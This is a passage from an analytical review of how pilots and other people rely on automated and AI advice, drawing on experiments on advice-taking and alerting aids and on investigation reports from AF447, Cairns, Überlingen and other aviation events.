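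Matching pilots' trust to the system's accuracy is a better aim for a display than raising trust, but the 2024 evidence that displays can do this is weak. Ternus asked pilots about 40 trust questions after each flight, and with that many comparisons, chance could produce about four significant differences. The system's messages were scripted and contained no deliberate errors, so nobody could compare the pilots' trust with its accuracy. The pilots felt better informed, but they may not have judged the system any better. McGuirl and Sarter's result is stronger on this point because they compared pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

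Several pilots forgot that they could open a message for more detail until they were reminded, so an explanation hidden behind a button may go unread. Pilots liked seeing where the information came from, and many wanted a link to the original source, which would make checking quicker. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations also helped when they made checking easier. The pilots were unsure how to interpret the confidence scale, and several said they would need experience with the system first.

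Pilots in DLR's research also wanted to know the system's limitations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. A general statement of limits may not be enough, since the pilots who overlooked the traffic in the Hamburg scenario had received one. Six pilots in Ternus's study said that during a diversion they would want this kind of traffic information, namely the capacity of nearby airports and where other aircraft were heading.

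### Misses and false alarms

An alerting aid can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Designers can often make one error less frequent and the other more frequent by changing how much evidence triggers an alert. That choice affects how people use the aid, even when the total number of errors stays the same.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, describes the aid's four versions in a presentation, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. One was always right and three were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. The researchers measured compliance, which is how often people agreed with the aid when it gave an alert, and reliance, which is how often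 they agreed when it was silent.

People complied more with alerts from the aid that was prone to misses, and relied more on the silence of the one prone to false alarms. This makes sense. Suppose 50 of 100 encounters are dangerous and an aid makes 30 errors. If all the errors are misses, its 20 alerts are all correct, but 30 of the 80 encounters in which it stays silent are dangerous. If all the errors are false alarms, 30 of its 80 alerts are wrong, but the 20 encounters in which it stays silent are all safe.

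The two kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts when the researchers made them equally noticeable. A trust questionnaire would therefore have given similar results for people who behaved in opposite ways. Yamani adds that trust accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

People who sensibly adapt to an aid's usual kind of error can still make mistakes when the rarer kind occurs. Someone who has learned to act on every alert from an aid that often misses problems is likely to act on its occasional false alert, which is a commission error. Someone used to frequent false alarms may relax when the aid is silent and fail to act when it misses a problem, which is an omission error. It is uncertain how strongly this applies in an airliner, because the unreliable aids erred about 30% of the time, a rate Yamani calls unrealistically high.

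*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found a similar effect on compliance among student pilots, who performed a tracking task resembling flight control while using an alerting aid to watch for conflicting traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less and their tracking improved. The researchers nevertheless concluded that higher false-alarm rates could be justified, because misses appeared to be harmful. They also found no benefit from three alert levels over two, so adding a middle level does not necessarily help people respond in proportion to the danger.

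An aid's errors can also reduce trust in other equipment. In Jackson's (2026) *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitoring two drones at once trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. If pilots generalise similarly, a diversion aid that often gives poor advice could make them doubt a correct warning from another system. An airline that counts only the aid's own errors would miss this effect.

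### What display design leaves to training

Designers can replace commands with descriptions where those are enough, put the source and age of the data beside each recommendation, and show when a recommendation is uncertain. They can also add a factor once somebody notices it is missing. A traffic column would probably have warned many of the pilots who chose Hanover. But it would not have revealed other missing factors, such as whether an airport can repair the aircraft, and a fuller table may make it harder to notice that anything is missing. Pilots still need to ask what the aid has left out, and to know enough about the situation to answer.

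Pilots also need practice with feedback to learn how reliable an aid's confidence figures are. Icing approaches in a simulator provide that feedback because the aircraft either recovers or stalls. Real diversions rarely provide it, because a crew that lands safely at one airport may never learn that another would have been better. Training would have to supply enough cases with known outcomes, including wrong recommendations made with high confidence.

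Display changes can create new training needs. If a software update makes an aid produce fewer false alarms but more misses, pilots who learned to relax when it was silent will have the wrong habit, even if its overall accuracy has improved. A notice giving the new accuracy would not correct that habit. Pilots need to know which kind of error has become more common and to practise responding to it.

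## How far people move their judgement towards AI advice

Researchers measure how far advice changes people's judgement by comparing their answers before and after they receive it. None of the pilot experiments described so far recorded an answer before the advice. The comparison can mislead, because people also change their minds when they look again without advice. Careful researchers therefore give some participants a second look without advice, and subtract the changes they make from the changes made by participants who received it.

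Researchers have rarely studied pilots in this way. Most of the evidence comes from officer cadets, medical specialists and people recruited online.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* involved aircraft only in pictures. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in an online experiment. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

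Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They began with five practice cases, with feedback and no time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test cases, five easier and five harder. In the harder cases the researchers hid one of the three features completely, so participants couldn't always work out the right answer.

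After their first answer, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. A message described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" (high confidence) or as still in testing and training (low confidence). The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one case in eight, they received no advice and could not revise their answer, so the experiment cannot show how often a second look alone would have led them to change it.

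| Cases with advice from | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any adviser | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| An AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| A human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| A high-confidence adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| A low-confidence adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The public changed their answers nearly twice as often as the cadets. This comparison is more reliable than the rates, because summary tables in the same paper give different rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the discrepancy. Both sets of figures cover all cases with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, so they are not switch fractions. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, the adviser would have disagreed in about half the cases, so the switch fractions were probably about twice as high.

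Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to either group. The cadets did respond to how much testing the adviser was said to have had, which the researchers interpret as well-calibrated trust. That was sensible given what they were told, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested, because the researchers set the accuracy of both at random. The cadets were trusting a description, much like a pilot who knows that an aid has passed certification but has never seen a record of its errors.

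The researchers measured harmful switching in the easier cases with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the advice. The public switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 cases (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). These totals include cases where the AI was right and this error was impossible. An analysis of only the wrong-advice cases, adjusted for differences between the groups, estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

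The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, and concludes that people were much more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion doesn't hold up, because the rejections seem to include cases where a cadet was right from the start, saw the AI agree and kept the answer. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched, and the 516 cadet cases are about as many as all the easier cases with AI advice, which suggests that cases where the cadet was already right weren't excluded.

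West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest that this training may explain the cadets' lower error rate. The groups differed in other ways too. Cadets got 77% of the practice cases right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The cadets also did the task three years later, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

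The cadets still made fewer errors after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and an index of AI knowledge and experience. None of these three factors predicted who made errors. Five practice cases are a rough measure of skill, so skill may still matter. People who knew more about AI were not noticeably better at rejecting its mistakes in this task, which is the more useful result for an airline.

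### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested experts on a task from their own work, using a working AI instead of scripted advice. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of all participants had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same ones with the AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

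With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it often matters whether the estimate reaches 25%. Participants reversed 67 of their 560 judgements about this threshold to match the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all judgements).

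The estimates could improve on average even if the reversed decisions did more harm than good, because a small shift near the threshold can change a decision while a large improvement far from it does not. Similarly, a pilot with plenty of fuel gains little from a fuel estimate that is 300 kg closer to the truth, but an error of 50 kg can matter close to the minimum.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies found similar rates, from 6% to 11%. We can infer little from this about how readily people defer, because the rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If this AI had put a fifth of the images on the wrong side of the threshold, the 38 reversals would be about a third of the cases where its advice was wrong. An aid that is wrong 1% of the time could never produce a rate above 1%, even if every pilot followed it every time.

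Harmful reversals were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence is stronger that participants moved further towards the AI's figure when rushed. In a statistical model, the weight on that figure was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, and a separate measure of reliance showed a similar, statistically significant rise. If an aid's fuel figure is 800 kg above the pilot's, a rise of 0.07 moves the final figure up by another 56 kg.

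The two-week gap between the rounds makes the AI's overall influence hard to measure. It helped participants forget the images, but an expert who judges an image twice may give different answers anyway. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 67 reversals might have happened without it. In the statistical model, a pathologist who ignored the AI could still appear to have moved towards it, because the AI's figure and a fresh look at the image both reflect the true percentage. The overall weight of 0.44 is therefore probably too high.

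Rosbach and colleagues treat the movement towards the AI as an anchoring bias. Some movement was justified, since the estimates became more accurate. The stronger evidence of bias is that participants moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was less accurate than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The measure of reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with under 5 years and those with over 15 (only two participants were in the first category). People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. An expert who relies less on every recommendation is less affected by bad advice but also benefits less from good advice.

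### Too little weight and too much

Psychologists studied advice from other people long before AI advisers existed. Harvey and Fischer introduced the weight of advice in the 1990s. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

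Rosbach and colleagues cite Soll and Larrick (2009) for a typical weight on advice of about 0.3. The same average would arise if three people in ten adopted the advice completely and seven ignored it, so it does not show that anyone moved 30% of the way. By the benchmark for independent and unbiased estimates, 0.3 is too low unless the adviser's typical error is at least one and a half times the person's own.

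People seem to move further towards advice from a machine than advice from a person. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Rosbach and colleagues put the average weight for algorithmic advice in that work at about 0.45, and cite a later study in which family doctors gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. A weight of 0.45 is slightly too low if the algorithm is as accurate as the person, but too high if its typical error is more than about 1.1 times the person's.

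Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform, and so seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved towards an algorithm whose errors they had not seen, whereas the aversion appeared after people had seen an algorithm make mistakes and had to choose one source or the other. The same pilot can react both ways to a reliable cockpit aid, relying on it heavily for years and then abandoning it after one conspicuous mistake. Something similar may have happened in the Telluride simulation, where nine of the 11 pilots stopped consulting the language model after a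 failed first scenario.

Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting pilots edit an aid's criteria, as in the Hamburg scenario, may therefore make them more willing to accept its advice without improving the advice.

A pilot who under-weights an aid on average over many flights can still make the errors that worry airlines, by over-weighting it when it is least accurate. When an aid's typical error is half the pilot's, its advice should get a weight of 0.8, and a pilot who gives it 0.45 relies on it too little. If old weather data near a storm raises the aid's typical error to three times the pilot's, the right weight falls to 0.1, and a pilot who still gives it 0.45 relies on it far too much. The pathologists' behaviour is consistent with this pattern, since they moved less towards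 poor estimates but still moved towards them.

People may adopt an AI's answer just to be safe, so a changed answer does not prove that they changed their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) describes an experiment in which participants wrote with the help of a chatbot. The opinions in their texts shifted towards those the model suggested, and so did their own opinions.

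### Harder decisions and repeated use

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), covers three experiments with laypeople as well as the diversion experiment with pilots. Zhang counted accepting any wrong recommendation as over-reliance.

In the first study, 47 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with help from an AI. Zhang suspected that the long series of tasks common in this research causes over-reliance, because participants get bored and stop thinking. One group therefore did all 50 tasks in a single session, while the other did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. As the tasks went on, over-reliance rose in both groups and decisions became faster.

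Long sessions may still make things worse, since 47 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. But boredom in one long sitting cannot be the whole explanation. The short sessions were closer to how an airline pilot uses an aid, making a few decisions at a time over a long period. Each pilot in the diversion experiment made only three decisions, so the results may understate the effect on pilots who have used the same assistant for a year.

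The other two experiments varied the difficulty. Two hundred people did the profession task, and Zhang rated a biography as harder when participants disagreed more about it. Another 34 did an image-recognition task while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity to measure mental workload. In both experiments, people were worse on harder cases at telling when to rely on the AI. In the profession task, explanations reduced over-reliance when cases were easy. This benefit shrank as cases became harder, and on the hardest ones explanations tended to increase over-reliance.

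Zhang suggests that people can use an explanation only if they already have some idea of the answer. When they have none, the recommendation is the best clue available. Following it may then be the right policy, even though it counts as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Someone who gets half of the hard cases right alone, with an AI that gets 70% right, will do best by accepting every recommendation, including the wrong ones. A higher rate of over-reliance in hard cases therefore does not prove that people are careless, but it does show that they are a poor safeguard in those cases, where an airline might most want one.

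### Experts and laypeople

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that much of the reported automation bias comes from testing the wrong people. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Of those that found it, five used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, on jobs such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their normal work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

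The tally contains a mistake, because the three categories add up to ten, not nine, but the pattern is clear enough. The explanation is also plausible, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly and face no consequences for a wrong answer about a stranger's criminal record. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that people in the experiment with 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

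Incentives may not be the only cause. Most studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche regard as harder than judging the present. Experts are also scarce, so studies of them may have few participants and can easily miss a real effect. If we simply count positive and negative results, a study that missed an effect is counted as evidence of no bias.

Pilots are the strongest evidence that expertise doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. Nearly all the airline pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues shut down a healthy engine on a false warning, and six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations in the Hamburg scenario chose the overcrowded airport. Both tasks were close to the pilots' normal work. The pathologists gave up correct judgements much less often, but they had the whole tissue image in front of them, whereas the Hamburg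 pilots had to think of traffic without any prompt. Expertise may protect people better when the evidence against the advice is in the material they are already examining than when they have to look for it. An experiment could test this by giving the same pilots wrong advice in both situations.

Expertise can also make people too resistant to advice. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. An airline can't assume that its most experienced captains will use an aid best, even if they are the least likely to be misled by it.

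### Pilots and an early weather forecast

One large questionnaire study, which did not involve AI, tested whether pilots anchor on information they received earlier. A news article, *Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions* (Staufenberg, 2016), gives a total of 754 pilots, but that figure appears to cover three separate experiments. About 200 pilots took part in the anchoring experiment, according to *Sorry to say, but your pilot's decisions are likely just as irrational* (Fradera, 2016).

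The pilots, who ranged from students to airline transport pilots, first read a good or a bad weather forecast. They then estimated cloud height and visibility from pictures of the view from a cockpit. Those who had read the good forecast gave higher estimates of both. The 56 pilots with more than 1,000 hours were especially susceptible. In *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, Walmsley (2016) had predicted that experience would reduce the effect.

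Andrew Gilbey, one of the researchers, told Staufenberg that such biases affected "pretty much all the pilots we tested". Perezgonzalez (2016), who had co-supervised Walmsley's thesis, disputed this in *Open letter to The Independent*. Perezgonzalez pointed out that the group with the good forecast judged the conditions correctly on average and that only the group with the bad forecast got them wrong. On average, both groups' decisions about continuing the flight were also consistent with the legal weather minimums. If so, the early information made some pilots too pessimistic, which is a much smaller danger than the headlines suggested.

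Neither claim about individual pilots follows from the group averages. Perezgonzalez counts the whole good-forecast group, half the sample, as unaffected, but a group's average can be correct even when many of its pilots are wrong. The good forecast may also have influenced that group without causing an error. If pilots tend to underestimate cloud height from pictures, a good forecast would raise their estimates towards the truth. A third group with no forecast could have shown whether the good forecast had an effect.

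Using a forecast is also reasonable, because it contains information about the weather and a judgement by eye is imprecise. The danger is in giving an old forecast as much weight as a new one. Walmsley describes a morning at Hamilton Airport in New Zealand when the forecast issued at 08:21 gave a few clouds at 3,000 feet and visibility of 30 km. By 09:30, the cloud was at 200 feet and visibility was 13 km, but the updated forecast was still an hour away. An AI aid using the 08:21 forecast could reasonably have recommended Hamilton.

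The forecast experiment complements the studies in which participants give a first answer before seeing advice. Its pilots had the outside information before they formed a judgement, as they would with an aid whose display is always visible. The results suggest that flying experience will not by itself stop early information from influencing pilots. They don't show how much a machine's recommendation would influence pilots compared with a forecast. Walmsley also tried prompting pilots to consider alternatives, with little success.

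### What carries over to crews

The result most likely to apply to pilots is that people may abandon an answer even after committing to it. Cadets, civilians and pathologists all gave up correct judgements to match wrong advice, though there is some doubt about how much of the pathologists' change was due to the AI. There is no obvious reason why pilots would be different. People also moved further towards advice under time pressure. This probably applies to pilots too, though the effect was small and a ten-second countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a busy cockpit.

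These rates do not transfer to airline crews, because they depend on how often the adviser is wrong, how good the first answers are and how serious a mistake would be, all of which are different on an airliner. The cadets' advice was right half the time, and an aid that unreliable would be useless for choosing between two airports. The cadets and pathologists also had no new information to seek between their first and final answers. A crew can call a dispatcher or ask a controller, so a pilot who switches may have found a good reason to do so. A simulator study of switching would need to record what the pilots checked before giving their final answer.

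None of these experiments tested two people deciding together, and a crew might use the aid to settle disagreements. Suppose two pilots choose between two airports and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree in 32% of cases. If they let the aid decide those cases, they will reject the correct pilot's choice whenever the aid is wrong. This could happen even if neither pilot trusts the aid much. An experiment could detect it by asking each pilot privately for an answer before the crew discusses the choice.

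An experiment that lasts one session also cannot show whether people's first answers get worse over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If the same happened to pilots, fewer would start with a correct judgement, so the number of harmful switches could fall even as their decisions got worse. An airline would notice this only if it also periodically tested how well its pilots choose without the aid.

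## What accident and incident reports show

Pilots in simulator experiments know that nobody can get hurt, whereas investigation reports describe crews in real aircraft. Flight recorders often give the timing of events to the second. The reports can show in detail how a crew came to follow a wrong command, but not how often this happens.

All six events below, the latest from July 2025, involved conventional avionics, not AI. Three are relevant to whether crews follow wrong recommendations. In those three, a flight director gave the pilots commands, which pilots can decline when other instruments contradict it. In the other three, a faulty instrument misled the crew, the crew missed a fault, or the crew went against a correct command.

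| Event | Kind of failure | What the system indicated | What contradicted it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 2009 | Wrong recommendation | Nose up | Stall warning and shaking | 54 seconds of continuous stall warning |
| Emirates 231, 2021 | Recommendation, cause not established | A command that the commander reported following into a shallow climb | Low altitude and climb rate | 32 seconds from lift-off to correction |
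| Embraer 190 at Cairns, 2025 | Wrong recommendation | Right turn, towards high ground | The published departure track | 12 seconds on autopilot |
| West Air Sweden 294, 2016 | Faulty instrument | Nose rising steeply | Two other attitude indicators | 80 seconds to impact |
| Sriwijaya Air 182, 2021 | Missed fault | No early alert of uneven thrust | Thrust levers, engine readings, roll angle | Enough to notice, according to investigators, then 23 seconds from the start of the descent |
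| Tupolev at Überlingen, 2002 | Correct recommendation rejected | Climb | A controller's instruction to descend | 36 seconds to collision |

### Flight-director commands

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the aircraft into a steep climb until the wings stalled. All 228 people on board died. In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, listed the flight director as one of several reasons why the crew may not have responded to the stall warning.

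The flight director's bars had disappeared and reappeared several times as the speed readings failed and recovered. Four seconds before the long stall warning began, the bars returned in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet per minute, with a slight nose-up command. The pilot flying kept the nose close to the bars, on average slightly above them. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and the aircraft shook, but neither pilot mentioned a stall.

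The BEA thought this pilot was probably trying to follow the bars without noticing that the mode had changed. Two details may have made the bars convincing. After such a failure, the autopilot stays off until the crew re-engages it, but the bars returned by themselves, as if the system's data were valid again. They also called for about 12.5° of nose-up pitch, a figure that appears in the stall procedure for take-off. A pilot who remembered that figure would have seen that the bars matched it, although it did not apply at cruising altitude.

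The airline's procedure for unreliable speed tells pilots to switch off the flight director because its commands may be wrong. But this protection only works if pilots recognise that the speed readings are unreliable, and the crew had not done so and never called for the procedure.

The bars don't explain the whole accident. The aircraft was already climbing when the bars first switched to holding a rate of climb. The pilot may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since many pilots associate shaking with excessive speed. Raising the nose would then have made sense. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning, so the crew may not have registered the stall warning.

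If the crew did register the stall warning, the pilot flying trusted one automated source too much and another too little, so "too much trust in automation" is a poor summary of the accident. Crews in earlier incidents had often doubted the stall warning, and on this flight it had sounded briefly at the start, which may have made it seem false.

The evidence from Emirates 231 is weaker. The Boeing 777 left Dubai for Washington in December 2021 with 372 people on board. According to *Shallow Initial Climb After Take-off* (2022), a preliminary report by the United Arab Emirates' civil aviation authority, the GCAA, the commander told investigators that the crew followed the flight director's command in the climb after lift-off. The aircraft never climbed faster than about 800 feet per minute, too slowly for the published departure. It could have gained at most about 430 feet before the crew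 selected take-off mode again, 32 seconds after lift-off. The flight director's bars then indicated a climb.

Tracking data obtained by The Air Current, an aviation news site, showed the aircraft at 175 feet and 262 knots over a residential district. A similar departure two days later passed the same point at 1,550 feet. The altimeter and the climb-rate display should have shown that something was wrong, though the pilots had little time to respond.

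During preparation, the commander had found the altitude selector at zero and reset it to 4,000 feet, which the flight data recorder confirmed. AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Dec 20th 2021, overran runway on departure* reproduces an airline notice warning pilots that a zero setting can put the flight director into a mode that holds altitude. If that happened here, the commander may have corrected the number without correcting the mode. A pilot reported following the command, but there is not yet a firm account of why it was wrong, because the GCAA's preliminary report gave no cause and no final report appears to have followed.

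The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) gives a much clearer account of a wrong command in *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026). On 24 July 2025, an Embraer 190 took off from Cairns after dark with 94 people on board. High ground partly surrounds the airport, so the departure required an early left turn onto a track of 030°. The flight management computer had set that track's position too early and too far out. When the aircraft turned more tightly than the computer had predicted, the flight director commanded a right turn to reach the misplaced track.

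The first officer was flying the correct left turn but briefly followed the wrong command, reducing the bank from 24° to 10°, then increased it again to 20° and completed the turn. Because the data show what the pilot was doing before moving towards the wrong advice, they are about as close as an incident can come to recording a first answer.

The first officer then engaged the autopilot while the flight director was still showing a command to turn right. The autopilot followed that command, which the pilot had just overruled, and the aircraft began to turn towards high ground. The captain noticed and called for a left turn. Twelve seconds after engaging the autopilot, the first officer switched it to a mode that held a selected heading. By then the aircraft was pointing 28° to the right of the required direction.

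The wrong command also caused problems after the crew had rejected it. They had forgotten to retract the landing gear, partly because the captain called "pitch rate" instead of "positive rate", the call that normally prompts retraction. The ATSB concluded that the unexpected turn command and some unrelated altimeter alerts delayed the discovery. More than three minutes after the turn back to the left, the captain noticed the extra noise and raised the gear while the aircraft was above the speed limit for doing so. Studies that measure only whether pilots accept wrong advice would count this case as a success, because they don't measure the attention needed to reject it.

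### A faulty instrument and a missed fault

West Air Sweden 294, a cargo flight from Oslo to Tromsø, crashed on 8 January 2016 because of false information, though no system had given the pilots a recommendation. Sweden's accident investigation authority, SHK, reconstructed the flight in *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016). The aircraft was flying level at 33,000 feet on a moonless night when the unit that measures pitch and roll for the captain's display failed. The display showed the nose rising from about 1° to 15° within two seconds and past 30° within five, although the nose had not risen.

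The captain lowered the nose, and the aircraft went into a dive. It exceeded its maximum operating speed after 17 seconds and hit the ground upside down after 80 seconds, killing both pilots.

The cockpit had three independent attitude indicators, so the crew could in principle have identified the false one by comparing them. The altitude and speed had also been steady when the nose first appeared to rise. But the captain's response soon made the true attitude abnormal as well. About 13 seconds into the event, the two pilots' displays showed red arrows pointing in opposite directions, and each display appeared to show an emergency.

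The displays also hid the caution that would have alerted the pilots that their instruments disagreed, because the designers had made the displays remove less important information when the aircraft was in an unusual attitude. In the simulator where the crew had practised for an instrument disagreement, the caution stayed visible.

SHK blamed the accident on "insufficient operational prerequisites" for managing a failure in a system with backups. It also criticised the lack of an effective way for the pilots to communicate in an emergency. Neither finding is about excessive trust in advice. A pilot flying at night has to use an attitude indicator, and the useful skill is comparing it with the other attitude indicators.

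On 9 January 2021, the crew of Sriwijaya Air 182 missed a visible and growing imbalance in engine thrust as their Boeing 737 climbed out of Jakarta on autopilot. According to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022), the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, reduced the left engine to as little as 34% while the right stayed at about 92%. The aircraft should have been turning right, but the uneven thrust rolled it to the left.

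The aircraft began to descend at about 10,700 feet and hit the sea 23 seconds later, killing all 62 people on board, according to a summary of *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022) by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT. The KNKT said that the pilots could have checked the engine readings, the positions of the thrust levers and the roll angle. This was an omission error: the pilots had received no recommendation, so teaching them to question recommendations would not have helped. They needed to keep monitoring an automatic system that seemed to be working.

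### A correct command rejected at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had collision-avoidance systems. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone and also handling a third aircraft on another frequency, noticed the conflict too late. Germany's accident investigation authority, the BFU, sets out the last 50 seconds before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

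| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems alerted their crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew began to descend; its system commanded a climb and the Boeing's a descent |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the climb command; the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
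| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio; neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew reacted |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system commanded a faster climb, and the copilot pointed it out again |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. Both had descended about 1,100 feet, so either descent would probably have been enough if the other aircraft had stayed level. The controller's late instruction could have worked by itself, but it became fatal because the Boeing's crew also descended, correctly following their own system.

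The Tupolev's crew could not have discovered this by checking the advice against what they could see. They had the Boeing on their display, and the pilot flying had also spotted it outside, but they needed to know what it would do next. The two systems had coordinated their commands so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend, while the controller knew of neither command.

The crew had some reason to give the controller priority over the system. One paragraph in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against the system's commands, but another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. A training guide described the system as a "back-up". The pilots had taken a course on the system but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU counted the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the staffing in Zurich.

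The order of the instructions probably mattered too. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed their system if the controller had not already told them to descend. Committing to a decision before the machine gives its advice can protect a pilot from bad advice, but this crew had already committed to descending, which made it easier for them to reject the system's good advice.

A course that taught pilots to distrust automation in general would make this error more likely. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 commands, 990 of them right, and pilots without the course would follow them all. If the course leads them to reject half the wrong commands and 2% of the right ones, it prevents 5 errors and causes about 20. Assuming all errors do equal harm, the course helps only if pilots reject fewer than about one right command in 200. The limit should be stricter for collision-avoidance commands,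 because the other crew may be relying on the pilot to comply.

The rules that would have helped in these cases were specific to each system. A crew should obey a collision-avoidance command even if a controller contradicts it, switch the flight director off when speed readings are unreliable, and compare the flight director's turn commands with the published departure. General advice to be sceptical of automation would have helped at Cairns, but it would have been fatal at Überlingen, where the crew needed to obey the collision-avoidance command.

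### Limits of accident evidence

Investigators mostly see the cases that went wrong. Suppose crews receive 1,000 wrong commands, reject 950 and follow 50, and two of those 50 flights end in accidents. Investigators who examine the two accidents will find that both crews followed the command, although crews followed only 5% of the wrong commands overall. Studying more accidents would not correct this bias, because the rejected commands would still be missing from the sample.

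Cairns is a partial exception. While investigating a landing-gear overspeed, the ATSB checked position data that the same aircraft had broadcast on earlier departures. On two of them, the computer had also placed the track too far out, and both crews had followed the flight director onto it. Without the landing-gear mistake, the ATSB might never have found those flights.

The broadcast data show where an aircraft flew but not what its flight director displayed. A crew that ignored the wrong command from the start would have flown the normal track, so the method can be used to identify crews who accepted the advice but is likely to miss those who rejected it. The data therefore don't establish that two crews in three followed the wrong command.

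A single accident also cannot show what the crew would have done without the aid, because there is no unaided group for comparison. The BFU's view that the Tupolev's crew would otherwise have climbed is plausible, but nobody could test it. The pilot of Air France 447 might have kept the nose up even without a flight director, because he remembered a pitch figure or feared flying too fast.

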